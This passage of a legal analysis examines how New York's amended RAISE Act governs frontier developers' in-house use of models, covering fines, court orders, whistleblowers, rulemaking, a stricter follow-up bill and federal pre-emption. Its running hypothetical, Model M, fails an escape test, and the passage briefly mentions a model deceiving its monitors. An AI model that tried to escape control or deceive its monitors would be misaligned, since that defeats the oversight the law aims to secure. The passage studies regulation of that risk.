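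This penalty applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model", a term the Act does not define. It defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The drafters most likely meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and Davis Polk describes the penalty as applying to those companies. A company could argue instead that the phrase means a model well above 10^26 operations, and that the Office cannot fine anyone until somebody sets the threshold. Courts tend to read unclear penalties narrowly, so the argument is not frivolous, but accepting it would mean the penalty applies to nobody.

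The same sentence covers models operating "in part" in New York but omits "in whole", which appears in the registration duty. Under a literal reading, a company that operated entirely in New York would escape the fine. A court would probably treat "in part" as a minimum. The Office could also try to settle both points by regulation.

### Which failures can lead to a larger fine

The attorney general enforces the rest of the Act. Under the 2025 text (the New York State Senate's print of S6953-B), she could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of section 1421 and up to $30 million for any later one. That section contained all the duties on in-house use, so she could seek a fine for a breach of any of them.

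The amended law limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only large frontier developers can be fined. California's limit is $1 million for every violation, according to Davis Polk. New York can now fine these developers for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with their own frameworks.

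| What goes wrong in-house | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer with less revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No framework, or one that omits internal use | Fine | No duty |
| Staff use breaks the company's framework | Fine | No duty |
| An internal-use summary is missing or too thin to comply | Fine | No duty |
| The company makes a materially false statement about risk from in-house use | Fine | Duty, but no fine |
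| The company does not report a critical safety incident in time | Fine | Duty, but no fine |
| The company skips its annual review of the framework | Fine only if this also breaks the framework | No duty |
| Staff use the model dangerously, but as the framework allows | No fine | No fine |

Large frontier developers can be fined for any statement that section 1421 prohibits, including those that mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Davis Polk says the Act provides no enforcement against frontier developers that mislead the public in this way, which is true only of smaller developers.

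A company that fails to file a disclosure statement might also face the larger fine, because the statement is arguably a document the company had to send. The daily penalty is "in addition to" any other penalty under the Act.

The Act has no rule for counting violations. If Model M's developer misses three quarterly summaries, the maximum fine could be $7 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. The company could reply that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already found an earlier one. If staff use Model M for 60 days after it fails its escape test, although the framework bars such use, that could be one violation or 60. The legislature set a daily fine for failing to register but not for breaking a framework, which suggests one. The maximum fine would then be $1 million, or about four and a half hours of the company's revenue.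 The 2025 maximum of $10 million would have been less than two days' revenue, so neither fine alone would do much to deter a company that valued the research.

Neither text lets victims sue under the Act. A business that Model M broke into would have to rely on other law, such as computer hacking law. Both texts let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, such as an outside testing firm that had left an internet connection open.

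### Whether a court can still order a company to stop

The 2025 text let the attorney general seek a fine and "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning a court order to do or stop doing something, or a judgment stating what the law requires. The text prohibited in-house use that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so if Model M's use had created one, she could have asked a judge to order the staff to stop. The violations section of the amended text mentions only fines.

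Other New York law probably fills part of the gap. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law, which can include violating other statutes. She can also issue subpoenas under that section, and could use them to obtain the internal assessments that the Office cannot demand.

A company could argue that the legislature removed the power to seek court orders as part of the bargain with Governor Hochul, and that the attorney general should not regain it through a general statute. But section 1424 of the amended text provides that the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and section 63(12) was existing law long before the RAISE Act. The 2025 text contained nearly the same clause as well as its own power to seek orders, so the clause is weak evidence that anyone meant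 it to replace that power. Its wording still favours the attorney general, though no court has ruled on the point.

Section 63(12) would not restore everything the amendments removed, because the attorney general can use it only against illegal conduct. Sixty days of use in breach of a framework looks like persistent illegality, and a judge could order the company to comply. A single late summary probably would not count as persistent illegality. If the framework allows the dangerous use, the company does not break the Act by continuing it, and the attorney general would have to rely on another law.

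An unregistered company risks more than the $1,000 fine. Section 1428 prohibits it from developing or operating a frontier model in New York, so its in-house use is unlawful whatever precautions it takes. On this reading, a court could order the use to stop until the company registered and paid. The same general statute might also allow orders against smaller frontier developers, on whom the Act imposes duties but no fines. If the investor-funded laboratory kept lying about its model's access to its own weights, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to stop.

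### Employees who report

Employees are the most likely to know that a company is misusing an unreleased model, but the RAISE Act does not protect them. Legislators dropped its ban on retaliation before the 2025 vote, though the law firm Jones Walker lists the ban as part of the Act.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise such concerns inside the company.

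New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers more people than SB 53 because it protects employees of every kind, former employees and independent contractors. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and they usually have to try to tell the employer before they go to a public body. The statute does not require an anonymous reporting channel.

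Suppose a programmer who has no role in safety sees colleagues using Model M after the failed escape test. SB 53 would probably not protect her, even in the California office. In New York, section 740 would probably protect her if the framework barred the use, because violating the framework is illegal. If the framework allowed the use, her protection would depend on the danger alone. Under the 2025 text, use that created an unreasonable risk was itself illegal, so the amendments have made some reports harder to protect, even though they did not change the Labor Law.

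### What the Office could add by regulation

Section 1429 lets the Office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The Office could use this power to list what an internal-use summary must contain, require a company to report that it made no assessments, or define "extensively". Each rule would add detail to a duty the Act already imposes. Davis Polk writes that the Office must give notice of proposed rules and take comments.

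The Office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The examples given are providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the Office. None mentions internal use, but the list is expressly not exhaustive.

Suppose the Office required a company to give notice within a week of staff starting to use an unreleased frontier model. If the rule were challenged, the Office seems to have the better case, because a notice about internal use is a reporting requirement and plainly serves transparency. An opponent could argue that "consider" permits only study, since the previous sentence uses "adopt". But an office needs no statutory permission to think about a rule, so the sentence makes more sense if it can lead to one. The opponent might also argue that the legislature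 had already chosen quarterly summaries as the way to report on internal use, and New York courts do sometimes strike down rules that decide matters the legislature kept for itself. If the rule stood, the notice would arguably be a document "required to be transmitted" under the Act, so failing to send it would carry the larger fines.

Section 1429 allows new duties only for reporting and publication, so it would not support a rule that capped the number of copies of Model M or kept the model away from training code. Hochul said in September that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. The Office could probably require a company to disclose whether it had one, but requiring the company to build one would almost certainly need new legislation.

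### Preparations by December 2026

The Office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, the deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act and a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. WRFA, a radio station in western New York, reported in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) that Department of Financial Services staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity were already working on the Act in September, and that the state expected to make more full-time hires within weeks or months. According to Jones Walker, the department is known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. That experience would help with questions such as how a company guards its model weights, but less with whether a model deceived its monitors.

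The registration portal has been open since 10 November. A week after it opened, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also enforce laws on chatbots and suicide, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. Identifiable victims are likely to file complaints under all of these other laws, but in-house use of a frontier model will rarely prompt such complaints, so the unit would have to look for it. EconoTimes reports that hiring is under way and mentions no proposed rules.

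### A second RAISE bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stricter bill, S10731, at the end of October. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes several provisions that bear directly on in-house use:

- Companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether models are speeding up the development of their successors.
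- They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
- Independent examiners licensed by the state would check their safety practices and risk assessments.
- The Office could limit the computing power used for training and automated research when this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- The attorney general could seek court orders to halt dangerous activities.

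The bill would replace the revenue test with a spending test to cover well-funded companies that have released nothing. A company would meet the test if it spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years. The laboratory that spent $500 million on its only large training run would be covered only if its other development costs brought the total above $1 billion.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now depend largely on what companies volunteer and on employees who sometimes risk their careers. Licensed examiners would reduce that dependence more directly than another written report. The limits on computing power are the bill's most intrusive element because officials would have to decide, before any harm occurred, how much research was safe. The bill lapses when the legislative session ends at the end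 of December unless both houses pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, but it has not done so for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, signed about a week before the 2025 text, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge inconsistent state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, although StateScoop describes this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The task force would have to persuade a court that the RAISE Act conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

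One possible ground for challenging the Act is the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. MultiState suggests that the Act's required link to New York could help it survive such a challenge. This defense is strongest where a company trains or uses a model in a New York office, because the state is then regulating activity within its own borders. It is weaker where a few New York employees send requests to a model in Texas and the company has to report on internal use across the country.

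The most direct threat from Congress came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban covered the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but states would have kept their power over AI deployment and use, and over general laws such as consumer protection, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced twice-yearly audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

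That division would have been hard to apply to internal use. Staff who write letters with Model M are using it, while researchers who use it to train Model N are also developing a model. New York could have argued that its duties on office use still applied, but its duties on research, where the larger risks lie, would have been the least likely to survive. The draft did not affect general laws, so section 63(12) would presumably have remained, but there would have been no enforceable frontier statute to use it with.

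By December the direction in Congress had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws. That wording may leave weaker state rules less secure. For instance, the injury conditions in New York's rule on reporting stolen weights make it weaker than the rule in the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July. But a company could comply with both by following the stricter one, so a federal law of this kind would probably leave the RAISE Act in force.

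The White House had not accepted state regulation when Hochul announced Gilman's appointment in September. An official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". If a court struck down part of the RAISE Act, a severability clause in the amending bill would preserve the rest, so summaries of internal use could still be required even if registration were not.
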